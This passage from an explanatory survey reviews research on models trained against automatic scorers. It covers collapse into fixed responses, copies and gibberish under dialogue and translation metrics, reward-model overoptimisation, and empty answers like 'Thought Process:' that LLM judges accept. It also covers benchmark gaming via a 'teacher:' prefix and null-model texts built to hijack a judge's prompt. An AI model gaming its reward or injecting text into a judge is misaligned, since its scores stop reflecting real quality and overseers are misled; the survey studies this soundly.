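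BlenderLM reads only from left to right, but the same reasoning applies. Two of its three fixed responses end with "if you don't mind me asking", a phrase whose first few words make the rest nearly certain. Even so, these responses probably weren't close to BlenderLM's maximum. The GPT-2 chatbot, which wasn't trained to do well on this metric, averaged 0.371 on DailyDialog and 0.462 on Empathetic Dialogues, more than either the fixed response or the copy. Strangely, Blenderbot's own responses got the lowest BlenderLM scores of any chatbot on all three corpora.

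USR's retrieval component was trained with only random turns as examples of bad responses, so its training did not penalise high scores for responses that copy from the conversation. This is consistent with the copied responses found on two corpora.

The fixed response about music on PersonaChat seems to contradict Mehri and Eskenazi's expectation that the retrieval part would score generic responses at about 0.5. But their argument concerns sentences that people use in many conversations, such as "I don't know". The sentences about music are generic only because the trained chatbot repeats them everywhere. They probably never occur in PersonaChat in exactly that form, so the network was not trained on them as random turns and did not learn to give them a low score.

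Mehri and Eskenazi anticipated part of the problem, warning that USR might not work for responses from a model too similar to USR's retrieval part. A chatbot trained only to raise that part's score is an extreme case.

The best evidence for the link between training and weakness comes from Sinha and colleagues. They trained MAUDE with all their kinds of bad response, then with misplaced sentences only (such as utterances from other dialogues), and then with damaged sentences only (words shuffled, dropped or repeated). These are the average scores on held-out PersonaChat conversations:

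| Response | Trained on both | Trained on misplaced sentences only | Trained on damaged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True response | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.99 |
| Random human utterance | 0.621 | 0.388 | 0.97 |
| Machine response to another context | 0.323 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Words dropped | 0.609 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Words shuffled | 0.182 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Words repeated | 0.036 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

When MAUDE was trained with only damaged sentences as bad examples, it scored a random utterance 0.97 and the true response 0.99. Context barely affected the score, so almost any fluent sentence would have scored well as a fixed response. When the bad examples were only sentences that didn't fit the context, MAUDE still gave a response with shuffled words 0.58. The model and the corpus were the same in both cases, so the choice of bad examples must have caused the difference.

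Adding a second kind of bad example to MAUDE's training also made it worse at detecting the first. When it was trained with misplaced sentences alone, a random utterance scored 0.40 below the true response, but with both kinds the gap shrank to 0.29. The random utterances' scores averaged 0.621 with a standard deviation of 0.344, so many of them must have scored close to 1. There were therefore many fluent sentences that scored highly in the wrong conversation.

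MAUDE also seems to give questions higher scores. Sinha and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of eight qualities, using conversations from 28 versions of a chatbot. The correlation was 0.728 for inquisitiveness and no higher than 0.37 for any other quality. This fits the fixed responses on DailyDialog and PersonaChat, which contain questions about cars, work and free time, but not the one on Empathetic Dialogues, which is about wanting to be a kid again. The correlation for avoiding repetition was −0.035. The researchers gave an example in which MAUDE failed to detect duplicated utterances, and suggested training it to recognise such degeneracy. They also planned to use MAUDE to train better chatbots, but such training can lead to responses like the car question.

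ATT scores copies low and gibberish high, the opposite of USR's retrieval part. Gao and colleagues had themselves tested copying, using a simple system that picks a turn from the context as its response. ATT ranked the human response above the copied turn in 96.7 per cent of cases. A plain classifier that they trained on human and DialoGPT responses did just as well, at 97.7 per cent, so the resistance to copying didn't come from ATT's adversarial training. Perhaps DialoGPT tends to echo the context, and the classifier learned to treat heavy overlap as a sign of a machine-generated response. ATT lost most of its resistance when they trained it without the relevance classifier, managing only 55.0 per cent, barely better than guessing.

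On the new corpora, ATT was at best moderately resistant to copying. On Empathetic Dialogues, it gave copies 0.054, just under half the human average and more than 50 times the score for Blenderbot's ordinary responses. On DailyDialog, copies and Blenderbot's responses both scored 0.0002.

The gibberish probably scores well because it looks unlike the machine responses that ATT saw in training. DialoGPT tends to write bland, tidy sentences, such as "I'm not sure what you're trying to say." Swearing and rows of exclamation marks are normal on Reddit, and if DialoGPT rarely produced them, the classifier could learn to treat them as signs of a human. Early in Gao and colleagues' training, an attacking chatbot similarly fooled the classifier with ungrammatical text in the style of an old Bible. They also found that attacks on the human-versus-machine classifier alone tended to work in most contexts,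 and added the relevance classifier to prevent this. Deriu and colleagues nevertheless found one response that the chatbot gave in 98 per cent of conversations when attacking ATT on Empathetic Dialogues.

Bad examples can't fully explain copying, however. GPT-3.5 was not specifically trained to tell true turns from random ones, yet as a judge it failed on 48 per cent of the context repetitions that Vasselli and colleagues made from DailyDialog. Ties account for some of these failures, but with weighted scores the rate was still 39 per cent. Some of the repetitions included the human response after the copied turn, so they are less bad than pure copies. GPT-4o, which also had no dialogue-specific bad examples, failed on 5 to 6 per cent, so a more capable model can largely avoid the mistake without them.

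## Optimisation against translation metrics, reward models and LLM judges

The dialogue metrics that Deriu and colleagues attacked were small networks by today's standards, and none of them compared the response with a human-written reference. A larger scorer, or one given the right answer, might be harder to game. Researchers have since trained models against translation metrics that use references, against reward models, and against LLM judges that check an answer against a known solution. Training went wrong with each kind of scorer, although some translation metrics were fairly robust and the models didn't always end up repeating a single response.

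### Translators that give one sentence for every source

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, ran much the same experiment on machine translation. They trained translation models on human translations in the usual way, then trained them further to raise their score on one metric. The models translated German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English.

The second stage used minimum risk training. For each source sentence x, the translator proposes twelve likely translations. The metric compares each one with the human reference y, and training lowers the quantity

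risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

where ŷ is a proposed translation, P(ŷ | x) is its probability and Δ is a loss that gets smaller as the metric's score gets higher. The translator therefore learns to move probability from low-scoring proposals to high-scoring ones.

BLEURT is a Google metric trained on human ratings of translations. When Yan and colleagues trained an English-to-German translator to maximise it, the BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent and BLEU fell to zero. The translator often produced the same long German sentence about a hotel with a good location and helpful staff, whatever the source. It gave exactly this translation for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version with one extra capital letter for another 386, which together make up 36 per cent of the test set.

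BLEURT gave the hotel sentence 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." So a metric that uses a reference can still be exploited if its network can learn to ignore the reference.

The other translations had become repetitive too. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the translator's output, which is highest when every translation is different. For 3,003 translations the maximum is log₂ 3003 = 11.55 bits, which the human references reached. The translator's output had 6.58 bits, the same as a set of about 96 equally common sentences.

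Optimising a German-to-English translator against BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model gives it, made the translator repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. After a few repetitions, the next "Mallorca!" is nearly certain, so the text scores well. Something similar happened with BlenderLM and the masked-language part of USR, which also reward predictable text.

These are the changes for English to German when each metric's own score was highest. A fall of more than 100 per cent means a positive score became negative.

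| Metric used in training | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, with reference | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, with source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −15.3% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

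Optimising for BARTScore caused collapse in five of the six translation directions. The exception was Finnish to English, where training raised BARTScore by only 1.2 per cent. Optimising for BLEURT caused collapse in translation into German and Chinese and seriously damaged translation into Finnish, where BLEU fell by half. It caused no collapse in translation into English, where COMET scores improved.

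Yan and colleagues trace the hotel sentence to the translator's training data, which contains many similar hotel reviews. A translator can easily produce the kinds of sentences that are common in its training data, and BLEURT happened to score these highly. They suspect that BLEURT's training data has the same bias, because it comes partly from the same sort of corpora. This explanation is plausible for German, but they don't show that an excess of stock sentences also caused the collapse in Chinese, for which they used a different corpus.

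Like BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are learned metrics trained on human ratings, but neither led to a universal translation. Yan and colleagues conclude that these two metrics may be more robust. They interpret the fall in BLEU as a sign that the translators had moved towards correct paraphrases. This could well be true of COMET, but it is less convincing for UniTE with source and reference, where BLEU fell from 28.4 to 17.3 and every metric outside the UniTE family also fell. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so some of them may have been worse.

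The metrics that showed no collapse may still be exploitable, for two other reasons. Yan and colleagues identify a collapse by disagreement between metrics, so, as they point out, they would miss any weakness that all the metrics share. COMET and UniTE are built on the same language model and may share weaknesses. The search may also have stopped early. Under BERTScore, COMET and UniTE, the score peaked within 800 training steps, whereas under BLEURT it kept rising for 5,750 steps in German. Like Blenderbot, the translator could easily have missed a high-scoring sentence that it would almost never produce.

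### How a reward model's score separates from quality

Developers build reward models for the very use that is risky with a dialogue metric, which is training chatbots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go before the responses get worse. (The first author is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao who worked on DialogRPT and ATT.)

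Asking people to rate the responses at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. This gold model compared pairs of responses and marked the better one, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised responses for a smaller model's score, the proxy score, and tracked how the gold score changed.

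They optimised by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. To measure how hard they had optimised, the researchers used the KL divergence, which says how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one:

KL = average of log (new probability / original probability)

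The KL divergence is an average over responses from the new distribution. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9 and the best of 60,000 about 10. A chatbot that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of log(1/p), where p is the original probability of that response. If the original chatbot would have given it once in a million times, the KL divergence is about 13.8.

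In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original chatbot. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

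With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the improvement from best-of-n is 0.75 at d = 1, 1.0 at d = 2, 0.75 at d = 3 and zero at d = 4. Reaching these values of d would require using the proxy to choose from about 6, 147, 22,000 and 24 million responses respectively. Best-of-n therefore rarely does catastrophic damage in practice, because nobody generates 24 million responses to one question, but reinforcement learning has no such natural limit.

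The paper chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it with n up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and the paper acknowledges that it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The fall in the gold score is more informative than the gap between the gold and proxy scores. If a proxy were the gold score plus random noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores would partly select for high noise. With equal variance in the gold score and the noise, only half of the proxy's gain would be a gain in the gold score. But in the simple cases that Gao, Schulman and Hilton analysed, the gold score would still rise, so a fall needs another cause. They mainly blame responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. Deriu and Cieliebak gave the same explanation for AutoJudge.

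Larger proxies and more training data made the fall smaller. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The researchers compared only two sizes of chatbot. The larger one started out better and gained less, but it didn't over-optimise more. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original version had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, and did not raise the gold score it could reach at a given distance from that version. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

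The gold model is also the main weakness of the experiment. It was a GPT-3 model, like the proxies, so a flaw common to both would have raised both scores. The experiment also can't show what happens when the people providing preferences are wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a robot hand from earlier research that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

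The rise and fall of the gold score has appeared repeatedly since 2022, in rather different setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train a chatbot directly on human choices, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the general shape is much better established than the exact equation.

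The 2022 experiments left open how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose an answer in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean when n is large. An optimiser with a KL budget of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, so it can gain about σ√(2K).

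The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which only a fraction p suits any given prompt. Nobody can learn from the comparisons which of the remaining responses are good. Putting the two limits together, the gain can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow no faster than log(pM). Their bound explains why the gains stop, but it doesn't explain why they later reverse.

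They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M increased from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score rose in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two curves fit that proxy about equally well. The square root fit the larger proxies better. Returns diminish sharply on either curve. On the square-root curve, raising the peak gold score by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

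This result covers best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the proxy, and their preference data came from a model. We therefore can't infer from it how much data would stop a chatbot from finding a degenerate response in reinforcement learning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicted that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation would help in proportion to log k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues later found such diminishing gains in experiments.

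More recent experiments replace the reward model with an LLM judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes chatbots trained on the verdicts of small judges with 1.7 billion parameters, using a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. All the chatbots eventually got very high scores from the judge they trained on. If that judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the gold judge's scores fell very low. With judges that reasoned first, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined less, but they still declined.

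*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that larger judges and larger chatbots are both associated with a higher peak gold rating. It does not call this a law because the fit has six coefficients for only 16 combinations of models and no runs were repeated.

### Empty answers that LLM judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking collapse, which occurred while training a language model to answer questions with known solutions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the model's answer and the correct solution, and replied yes or no to whether the answer matched the solution. The model received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

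In one run, the answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers tested the trained model on 5,000 new questions, its entire answer was "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of cases, and most of the others were similar openers with nothing after them, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90 per cent of these answers as correct.

The run included a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, but a penalty of this size is weak protection. Suppose the original model would have stopped after the opener once in a million times. Always doing so has a KL divergence of 13.8, which costs 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.14. With 90 per cent acceptance, the opener still earns 0.9 − 0.14 = 0.76, more than honest answers that the judge accepts 70 per cent of the time. (This ignores the scaling that the researchers applied to the rewards.)

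Zhao and colleagues went on to test other judges with ten empty answers. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, including the word for "solution" in four languages. They paired each answer with about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks, three of them mathematical: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (olympiad-level problems). The false-positive rate is the share of these empty answers that a judge accepts. These are the results for ten judges, the first three of which their developers had trained specifically to check answers:

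| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate | Answer and benchmark with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K, and "Solution", AIME |
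| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |

For training, the highest rate again matters more than the average. General-Verifier looks reasonably safe on average, but it accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 87 per cent of the AIME problems. The rates also vary by benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7 per cent of the empty answers on one general benchmark and 28 per cent on AIME, while o1 accepted 17.6 per cent on GSM8K and 0.4 per cent on AIME.

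The usual check, which compares a judge with human graders on ordinary answers, would not have revealed any of this. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample contained real attempts at a solution, as validation samples for dialogue metrics do.

It's odd that a model that can solve many of these problems accepts a blank space as the solution, even when instructed to reject incomplete answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own result rather than with the answer they were given. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7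 to 2.8 per cent on MATH.

But on NaturalReasoning the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. And Llama 3 8B accepted 82 per cent of the empty answers on AIME, although a model of that size can't solve most olympiad problems. So this explanation probably holds for some judges and benchmarks, and in other cases judges accept empty answers for a different reason.

More reasoning didn't reliably help judges reject degenerate responses. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the rate at which it accepted them on GSM8K rose from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. The same procedure lowered Llama 3 8B's rate on AIME from 82 per cent to below 10.

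Removing the known openers from a chatbot's output wouldn't solve the problem, because there are many more. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for sentences similar to the known openers, and GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the GSM8K questions. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) lists other sequences of a few tokens, many of them fragments of code, that can flip a judge's decision. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of the published weaknesses a model learns to exploit when it is trained against a given judge.

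The judges in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are evidence that a large, generally capable judge can have this weakness, but not an estimate of how often a current one does.

### Fixed responses, copies and longer answers

Here are the outcomes alongside those for dialogue, with the amount of training for each. An update means something different in each setup, so the update counts are only a rough measure of training effort.

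| Scorer | Amount of optimisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue metrics | 7,500 updates | Mostly one fixed response, sometimes a copy or a template |
| BLEURT, English to German | 5,750 updates | One hotel sentence, in two versions, for 36% of sources |
| BARTScore, German to English | 1,900 updates | One word repeated |
| Reward models | Best of up to 60,000, or reinforcement learning without a penalty | Gold score rises, then falls |
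| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 30,000 questions, four attempts at each | One empty opener for 94% of questions |

Optimising against translation metrics and an LLM judge also produced fixed responses, so the collapse isn't limited to small dialogue metrics. Copying seems to depend more on the task. A translation model that copies its source produces the wrong language, and a model that answers questions can't copy the solution because only the judge sees it. In conversation, the model can see the text it would copy, and that text shares its topic with a good response.

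The reward-model experiments are harder to classify because they report scores with little description of the responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton do mention that in other experiments with the same setup, optimised chatbots wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. The 2024 study of direct alignment found that models with less capacity, or models kept closer to the original model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

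A preference for length is harder to notice than an irrelevant hotel review. Long answers can all be different, so the share of identical responses stays at zero, and each may be a fair attempt at the question. The same would be true of flattery, which none of these studies measured. A gold model that shares the proxy's preference for long or flattering answers would not reveal the problem either.

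The results for LLM judges need care when applied to dialogue. Zhao and colleagues' judges were given the correct solution, and a blank space is wrong for every question, so each acceptance is clearly an error. Conversation has no such solution, and a stock reply like "I'm so sorry to hear that" is sometimes fine. A judge that rates conversation therefore has less information, which might make it easier to fool. But it can't make the mistake of solving the problem itself instead of assessing the answer.

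## Gaming in a shared task and on chatbot leaderboards

When a metric decides a ranking, people also optimise for it by checking their scores, changing something and submitting again. In 2023, DialogRPT helped decide a competition between research teams. One team's responses ranked sixth as written and third with one extra word at the start. A year later, other researchers topped chatbot leaderboards with a program that always gives the same answer.

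### How the BEA 2023 shared task ranked its entries

In a shared task, teams compete on the same problem with the same data. *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which each system read a fragment of a real English lesson, held over text chat, and wrote the teacher's next turn. In one fragment, the student has just completed "plug it __" with "in", and the real teacher then asks for the opposite. The test set had 273 fragments, and the corpus's licence limited each to 100 tokens.

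Eight teams put ten entries on the final leaderboard. The organisers scored them with BERTScore, which compares a response with what the real teacher wrote, and with DialogRPT, which Gao and colleagues had trained largely on the popularity of Reddit comments. The organisers chose these two partly because many other dialogue metrics were complicated to install. They ordered the entries by their average rank on the two metrics.

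Human raters judged only the three entries that the metrics ranked highest. Comparing these three and the real teacher in pairs took 4,914 judgements, and rating all ten would have taken many more.

### The "teacher:" prefix

A team from Cornell University, whose systems Hicke, Masand and colleagues (2023) describe in *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*, entered GPT-4's responses twice. The second entry had the same responses with "teacher:" in front of each. Tack and colleagues report these scores, with ranks among the ten entries in brackets:

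| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with "teacher:" |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT, overall | 0.36 (6) | 0.47 (1) |
| DialogRPT, upvotes | 0.40 (6) | 0.52 (1) |
| DialogRPT, relevance to the context | 0.93 (4) | 0.86 (8) |
| DialogRPT, looks human-written | 0.98 (3) | 0.98 (2) |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.70 (6) | 0.70 (5) |
| Mean of the two deciding ranks | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The prefix, a single meaningless word, raised the overall DialogRPT score by 0.11, or about 30 per cent. Excluding this entry and the winner, the entries' scores differed by no more than 0.08, so the prefix added more than the gap between any two of them.

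The formula for the overall score shows where the gain came from. As Vasselli and colleagues write it, the score is

(upvotes + 0.48 × depth − 0.5 × width) × (relevance + human-likeness) / 2

where depth predicts how long a thread the response would start and width how many direct replies it would get. The second bracket, halved, fell from about 0.96 to 0.92 with the prefix. The first must therefore have risen from about 0.38 to 0.51 (roughly, since these are averages over the test set). The whole gain came from the part that predicts popularity on Reddit, while the relevance model, quite sensibly, marked the responses down. UniEval, which has no such part, failed on at most 7 per cent of speaker tags when Vasselli and colleagues later tested it.

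The prefixed entry also displaced another team's system, S-ICL, which used ChatGPT and would otherwise have gone to the human raters in third place under the organisers' rules. The raters ranked all three finalists above the real teachers, and some objected to the teachers' typing errors. GPT-4 came third among the finalists. So one good system probably took the place of another, and nobody knows which one the raters would have preferred.

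It isn't clear why the team added the prefix. Their preprint doesn't mention it, and entering both versions openly looks more like an experiment than an attempt to cheat. Another team could easily have got the same bonus by accident, because GPT-3.5 sometimes puts "Teacher:" in front of its replies unasked. The winning team removed the label in routine cleaning, but a team that didn't might have scored higher without knowing why.

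### One greeting for every student

Another team, Baladón and colleagues, tried a baseline that answered "Hello" to everything. According to Tack and colleagues, the baseline had the best DialogRPT upvote score and the best BERTScore precision.

The second result follows from how BERTScore works. Precision takes each word of the response, finds the most similar word in the teacher's reply and averages the similarities. "Hello" needs only one good match. Recall does the same for each word of the teacher's reply, and a one-word response can't match many of those. The score that counted in the ranking was F1, which combines the two:

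F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A hypothetical precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.40 give an F1 of 0.53, while most entries had about 0.70. The two scores on which "Hello" came first were used directly in the ranking only to break ties, so "Hello" wouldn't necessarily have reached the human round. But the upvote score also feeds into DialogRPT's overall score, and a developer who chose between systems by upvote score alone would have picked "Hello".

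BERTScore can also score a wrong reply above a correct one in a lesson. In an example from Hicke and colleagues, the teacher's reply is "plugged out". BERTScore gives 0.91 to the wrong reply, "plugged in", and 0.90 to the correct one, "disconnected".

The Cornell team also used both metrics as a reward. They trained Flan-T5, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, counting BERTScore and DialogRPT's upvote score equally. On validation data it reached 0.89 on BERTScore and 0.71 on DialogRPT, and the researchers concluded that it had managed to hack the metrics. On the test data the scores fell to 0.66 and 0.34, against 0.80 and 0.70 for GPT-4. (These DialogRPT figures aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.)

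This looks different from the collapses that Deriu and colleagues found. A fixed response scores about as well in new conversations as in old ones, which makes it useful to a chatbot that learns from the metric, but whatever Flan-T5 had learned did not carry over to new conversations. Hicke and colleagues suspect that the cause was how the lessons had been cut into fragments, or a difference between the training and test data. The first explanation is a little doubtful, because they had tried to remove training fragments that overlapped with the validation data.

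### Why reranking worked for NAISTeacher

The winning team optimised for DialogRPT too, and human raters also ranked its system first. As described in *NAISTeacher* (Vasselli, Vasselli and colleagues, 2023), the team sent GPT-3.5 several differently worded prompts, some asking for one reply and some for three, which probably gave around a dozen candidates per fragment. They discarded candidates that contained profanity, spoke as the student or asked for pronunciation practice, which makes no sense in a text chat. They then submitted the remaining candidate with the highest DialogRPT score.

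Raters from the education sector ranked the three finalists and the real teacher from 1 (best) to 4:

| | NAISTeacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds like a teacher | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Understands the student | 2.07 | 3.10 |
| Helps the student | 1.87 | 3.09 |

Picking from a short list of candidate responses limits the damage a bad metric can do. Suppose GPT-3.5 would write a certain degenerate response once in a million attempts. With twelve candidates, that response has at most a twelve-in-a-million chance of being on the list, however highly the metric scores it. But reinforcement learning can train the model to give that response in nearly every conversation.

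The candidates on the list are also ordinary answers, much like the responses developers use to validate their metrics. If the metric picks the wrong one, the student gets a slightly worse reply rather than nonsense. Deriu and Cieliebak found the same with AutoJudge, which helped when it was used to choose among five chatbots but failed as a reward.

DialogRPT's preferences still affected which replies the students would have seen. In one fragment, the teacher gives the student the words "Australia used" and asks them to continue the sentence. The submitted reply supplies the rest of the answer, and DialogRPT gave it 68.17 (scores are multiplied by 100). A candidate that corrected part of the student's earlier attempt and asked them to revise it got 50.34. Vasselli and colleagues describe this kind of reply as a common error and attribute it to the reranker.

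The team also used the scores to build one of its prompts, which showed GPT-3.5 the highest- and lowest-scoring replies from a first round as examples of good and bad teaching. This raised the average DialogRPT score from 36.5 to 40.9 before any reranking, compared with 32.8 for the real teachers. The "exceptional" example wrongly tells the student to use "the present tense verb 'built'", when "built" is a past participle there. Replies from this prompt made up 72 of the 273 replies the team submitted. The team stopped using the prompt for dialogues in which the teacher had spoken last, despite its good scores, because the replies often read as if the student had said something in between. They noticed this only by reading the output.

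The result therefore doesn't clearly show that DialogRPT is a good reranker. The raters didn't compare the chosen candidates with randomly chosen ones, so the result may be due mostly to the prompts and GPT-3.5 itself. ADAIO, which came second in the human evaluation, used GPT-3 with carefully written prompts, and Tack and colleagues don't mention it using DialogRPT for reranking.

### Constant outputs on LLM-judged leaderboards

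By 2024, chatbot developers were advertising their models with win rates on benchmarks scored by an LLM judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three such benchmarks with a "null model", a program that ignores the instruction and always returns the same text. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and in MT-Bench it scores each answer from 1 to 10. The judge for all three was a GPT-4 version from November 2023.

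The researchers first tried fixed sentences, written with ChatGPT's help, that contained self-praise or a request for a high rating. These won less than 1 per cent of the comparisons on AlpacaEval, so plausible stock sentences worked much less well on this judge than on MAUDE or ADEM.

The version that worked didn't try to look like a good answer. It imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, so that the judge lost track of which text it was supposed to compare. The researchers then improved it with an automatic search that tried small changes and kept those that made the judge favour it more. They ran this search on public instructions from another dataset and never used the benchmarks' own questions. The results, next to the best verified scores of real models before October 2024, were:

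| Benchmark | Best real model | Constant text, written by hand | Constant text, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, first-turn score for the constant text | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error, so that result is a tie. On AlpacaEval, the best unverified entry had a raw win rate of 77.6 per cent, slightly above the null model's. But a text that answers nothing should lose practically every comparison, so even a tie with the best chatbots means the judge failed completely.

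AlpacaEval corrects win rates for length because judges tend to favour long answers, and model developers could exploit this. The constant text was short, so the correction raised its win rate by almost ten points.

Agreement with human ratings was again a poor guide to robustness. Zheng and colleagues also tried Llama 3 70B as a judge, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 68.8 per cent of cases, compared with 69.2 per cent for a GPT-4 judge. Yet the hand-written text had a length-controlled win rate of 0.4 per cent with Llama and 76.8 per cent with GPT-4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it follows instructions better. A longer search, however, raised the win rate with Llama to 95.1 per cent.

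This weakness differs from those of the dialogue metrics. DialogRPT gave "teacher:" itself a high score, while the GPT-4 judge treated part of a response as part of its instructions. A chatbot in training would be unlikely to produce such an elaborate text by chance, but a dishonest competitor could write one. They could also attach it to real answers, which is harder to notice than a constant response. When Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5's answers, the win rate went above 90 per cent.

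### The leaderboards since 2024

Zheng and colleagues' attack was a demonstration, and they told AlpacaEval's maintainers about it. In a GitHub request, *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), they introduced their findings and proposed adding the null model to the project. The maintainers accepted the request on 23 October 2024.

Accepting the entry made the problem public but didn't fix the judge. AlpacaEval's developers say on their leaderboard page that its rankings correlate closely with those based on human annotators, but a judge can score ordinary answers much as people do and still give a null model a high score. The project now seems to be largely dormant. OpenTrain's *Length Controlled AlpacaEval*, a page that tracks research code, reported in August 2026 that nobody had updated the repository for 358 days.

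Developers may be leaving AlpacaEval for a different reason. FutureAGI, which sells evaluation tools, no longer uses AlpacaEval scores in internal comparisons because the best models' scores are too close together. The company still has an LLM judge compare answers as AlpacaEval does, but on its customers' prompts, and it recommends a newer version of Arena-Hard-Auto alongside such private tests. Keeping the questions private wouldn't have stopped the null model, which succeeded without access to them. Win rates from a 2023 judge don't show whether the null model would still succeed with the judges of 2026.

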